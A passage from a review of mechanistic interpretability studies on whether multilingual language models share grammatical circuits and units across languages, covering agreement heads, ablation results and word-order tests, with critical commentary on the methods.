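Another approach is to find the circuit for a task, the set of components that together perform it, in each of two languages and compare the circuits. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) did this for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, using English and Spanish sentences. In both languages, head 13.7 had the largest patching effect of any head at the last word. Its output varied along one direction depending on whether the subject was singular or plural, and a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network responded to that direction. The neuron promoted plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

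Head 13.7 attends broadly to the context, so an attention map would not have identified it as a subject finder. Patching showed that, in the English sentences, words after the subject, such as "that", already carried information from the subject by the middle layers. A head can therefore obtain the subject's number without attending to the subject.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Most other likely next words stayed the same. The circuits differed later in the model, where the feed-forward network in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. Two other Gemma models also had a single dominant head for number, but in Gemma 2 2B the English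 direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

This is strong evidence that English and Spanish share a signal for grammatical number in Gemma 2B. It doesn't show whether languages with different word orders share one, because the subject came before the verb in both the English and Spanish sentences.

Chinese is a more distant comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, gave BLOOM 560M, a multilingual model, English and Chinese versions of prompts like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured how often each head was active. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English. The important heads also had the same functions in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name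 or copying the other name.

The researchers studied how models choose the name that appears only once, and found nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 Small, an English model, and a separate Chinese model with the same architecture. The two models share no training text, so similar circuits can arise because the task has a convenient solution. But the task needs little grammar, so the result may not extend to syntax.

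The circuits diverged for the past tense, where English verbs usually add "-ed" but Chinese verbs don't change. In Qwen2 0.5B, the two languages shared a head that copies the verb, but a second head, which promotes past-tense forms, was often active only in English. The feed-forward networks also helped produce the English ending. The Chinese result is less secure because the right verb was the model's top choice in just 26% of the Chinese prompts, compared with 58% in English.

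A much larger study, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), suggests that this division follows grammar. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues patched heads in six models and 29 languages, using prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". They measured each head's effect on the verb ending and correlated these effects between languages. The correlation averaged 0.59 among languages whose verbs change with the subject.

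On a broader measure that also works for verbs that don't change with their subject, the languages whose verbs do change resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. English was in between. In all six models, the attention heads' behavior on English was closer to their behavior on the languages with changing verbs when "he" or "she" required an "-s". Part of this shift could be noise, because when both prompts call for "speak", patching has little to restore, and small random effects correlate poorly.

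Even this broad sample doesn't test word order, because the pronoun comes before the verb in every prompt. The researchers' initial 34 languages included Irish and Welsh, which normally put the verb first, but neither had enough usable prompts to stay in the analysis.

### Units that different kinds of agreement share

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched more widely, without choosing heads or directions in advance. They studied units, meaning single numbers in the residual stream after each layer, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they ranked the units by how much more strongly each responded at the last token of grammatical sentences than of ungrammatical ones, and selected the top 1%.

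The selection was stable when the researchers split a set in half and searched each half separately. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. In a control that arbitrarily labeled half the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was also about 1%, so the selected units weren't simply those with unusual activity in every sentence.

To find out whether the units matter, the researchers selected them using one half of each set, ablated them, and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

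| Units ablated | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% | One overall average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Setting 1% of units to zero clearly hurts performance more when the units are the selected ones than when they are random, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Gemma 3 4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.7, while DeepSeek 7B lost only 0.8 and the other four lost between 3.9 and 5.5. Without Gemma, the average loss falls from 7.6 to 5.4 points.

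The advantage over random units shrinks to about 2 points when 5% of units are set to zero or when units are replaced with an average instead. This average represents normal activity poorly because the researchers used one value for all units in all layers instead of each unit's own mean. It could disturb random units more than zero does, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the smaller advantage makes the size of the syntactic effect uncertain.

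Kryvosheieva and colleagues next compared the units for different grammatical phenomena. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, although one in Gemma made the top 1% for 52. Some sets tested agreement, which in English occurs between determiner and noun ("these cats"), subject and verb ("the cats sleep"), and pronoun and antecedent ("the girls saw themselves"). Sets testing different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, but only 6% to 8% with sets testing other phenomena.

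The researchers also selected units that respond when a noun or verb is swapped but the sentence stays grammatical. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly reflect syntax, but 13% is higher than the agreement units' overlap with other grammatical phenomena and close to the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. Some of the sharing may therefore come from a general response to unexpected words.

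A separate search within each layer linked agreement mostly to the outputs of feed-forward networks. Attention outputs played a larger role in phenomena that often connect distant words, such as filler-gap dependencies. A model could therefore share agreement units between languages without using the same attention heads.

### From two languages to 57

The tests in other languages used Gemma 3 4B. Russian agreement shared about 10% of its units with English agreement and 5% to 6% with other English phenomena. For Chinese, the overlap with English agreement averaged 2.2%, and most of that came from classifiers, the words that Chinese places between a number and a noun. The overlap for pronoun number and pronoun gender was about 1%, no more than expected by chance.

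Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that different kinds of agreement also share units within Chinese. This holds only weakly for pronouns and does not hold for classifiers, whose units overlapped by 0.5% with those for other kinds of agreement and by 2.1% with those for other phenomena. Classifiers depend on a noun's meaning, such as its shape or whether it is alive, so they may be grouped with verb endings only because both are called agreement.

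Finally, the researchers compared subject-verb agreement across 57 languages. They used databases of grammatical features to score each pair of languages for syntactic similarity, and found that more similar languages tended to share more units (rank correlation 0.46 over 1,586 pairs). In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

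The correlation is moderate, and the large number of pairs makes it look more certain than it is, because each language appears in many pairs. The similarity score also combines word order with other grammatical features. Czech and Serbo-Croatian have similar word order, but they also share ancestry and have similar vocabulary and endings.

### Do case endings make up for scrambled order?

If a model relied on case endings where a language has them, scrambling should do less harm in Russian than in English. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested this with two bidirectional models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They hid one content word per sentence and measured how often the model restored it exactly after they altered the sentence. They swapped governors with one of their dependents, shuffled every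 word, or replaced all words, including the hidden one, with their dictionary forms.

The results for XLM-R, in percent:

| Language | Original | Governors swapped | All words shuffled | Dictionary forms | Words moved by the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 46 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 48 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 45 |
| German | 33.8 | 16.8 | 1.3 | 15.0 | 34 |
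| Russian | 29.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 57 |

Russian's endings did not visibly help the models cope with swapped governors. XLM-R lost about 73% of its accuracy in Russian and 74% in English, and multilingual BERT showed much the same pattern. Accuracy in German fell by only about half, which Feldman and colleagues link to the language's endings and function words. But the swaps moved the fewest words in German and the most in Russian, so the manipulation wasn't equally severe across languages.

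The test is also harsh on Russian. Speakers can reorder whole phrases, but swapping a noun with its preposition is as ungrammatical in Russian as in English. A fairer comparison would move complete subjects and objects and then test which noun the model treats as the subject, because restoring a missing word depends on much more than knowing who did what.

Stripping the endings sharply lowered accuracy in Russian, German and Spanish but had no effect in Chinese, which has almost none. The models therefore use the endings or are at least disrupted by their absence. In Turkish, accuracy was already so low on the original sentences that the changes could lower it only slightly.

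### Vocabulary, family and the weight of English

A shared component may reflect shared vocabulary rather than shared grammar. Multilingual BERT uses one list of word pieces for all languages, so French and Spanish have many tokens in common, and a probe could transfer between them through those tokens. Chi and colleagues say they can't rule this out for every pair of languages, but their Arabic results make shared vocabulary unlikely to be the whole explanation. Farsi uses a form of the Arabic script and has borrowed many Arabic words, yet a probe trained on Czech recovered more of the syntactic links in Arabic (68.6%) than one trained on Farsi did (64.0%). The probe trained on Arabic also did worse on Farsi than a baseline that links each word to the next.

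The effect of family resemblance is harder to separate from that of grammar, since related languages usually have similar grammar. The study by Gidi and colleagues comes closest to separating them, because its groups don't follow family lines. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are in the group without verb endings, although they are closely related to Icelandic and German, while Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish are in the other group with most European languages. The 57-language comparison has no such safeguard. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) controls for ancestry and contact when comparing attention during translation between languages with the same word order and with different orders. The effect of order depended on the source language. Languages with the verb before the object also looked more alike than verb-final languages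 did, the opposite of what linguists would expect.

That asymmetry might reflect training data, which contains plenty of English and other languages with the verb in the middle. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) found no advantage for verb-middle or verb-final order in models trained on 5 megabytes of a single language. With a gigabyte, verb-final languages took about 10% more bits to encode. The advantage for verb-middle languages was associated with data quality and the amount of text a language has, rather than with word order.

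Training mostly on English could also lead directly to shared components, if a model learned grammar from English and fitted other languages to it. Brinkmann and colleagues found about as much overlap in Aya, which was trained on a broader mix of languages, as in Llama 3. This suggests that the overlap doesn't require mostly English training data. But Aya's training data also includes English, and its autoencoder was trained on the same mostly English text as Llama 3's.

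Artificial languages would make it easier to isolate the effect of word order. Researchers could train one model on ordinary English and on a verb-final version of English, marked by a tag at the start of each text. The two languages would have the same vocabulary, ancestry and amount of data. If patching identified the same agreement heads in both but different heads for linking verbs and objects, the difference would have to come from word order.
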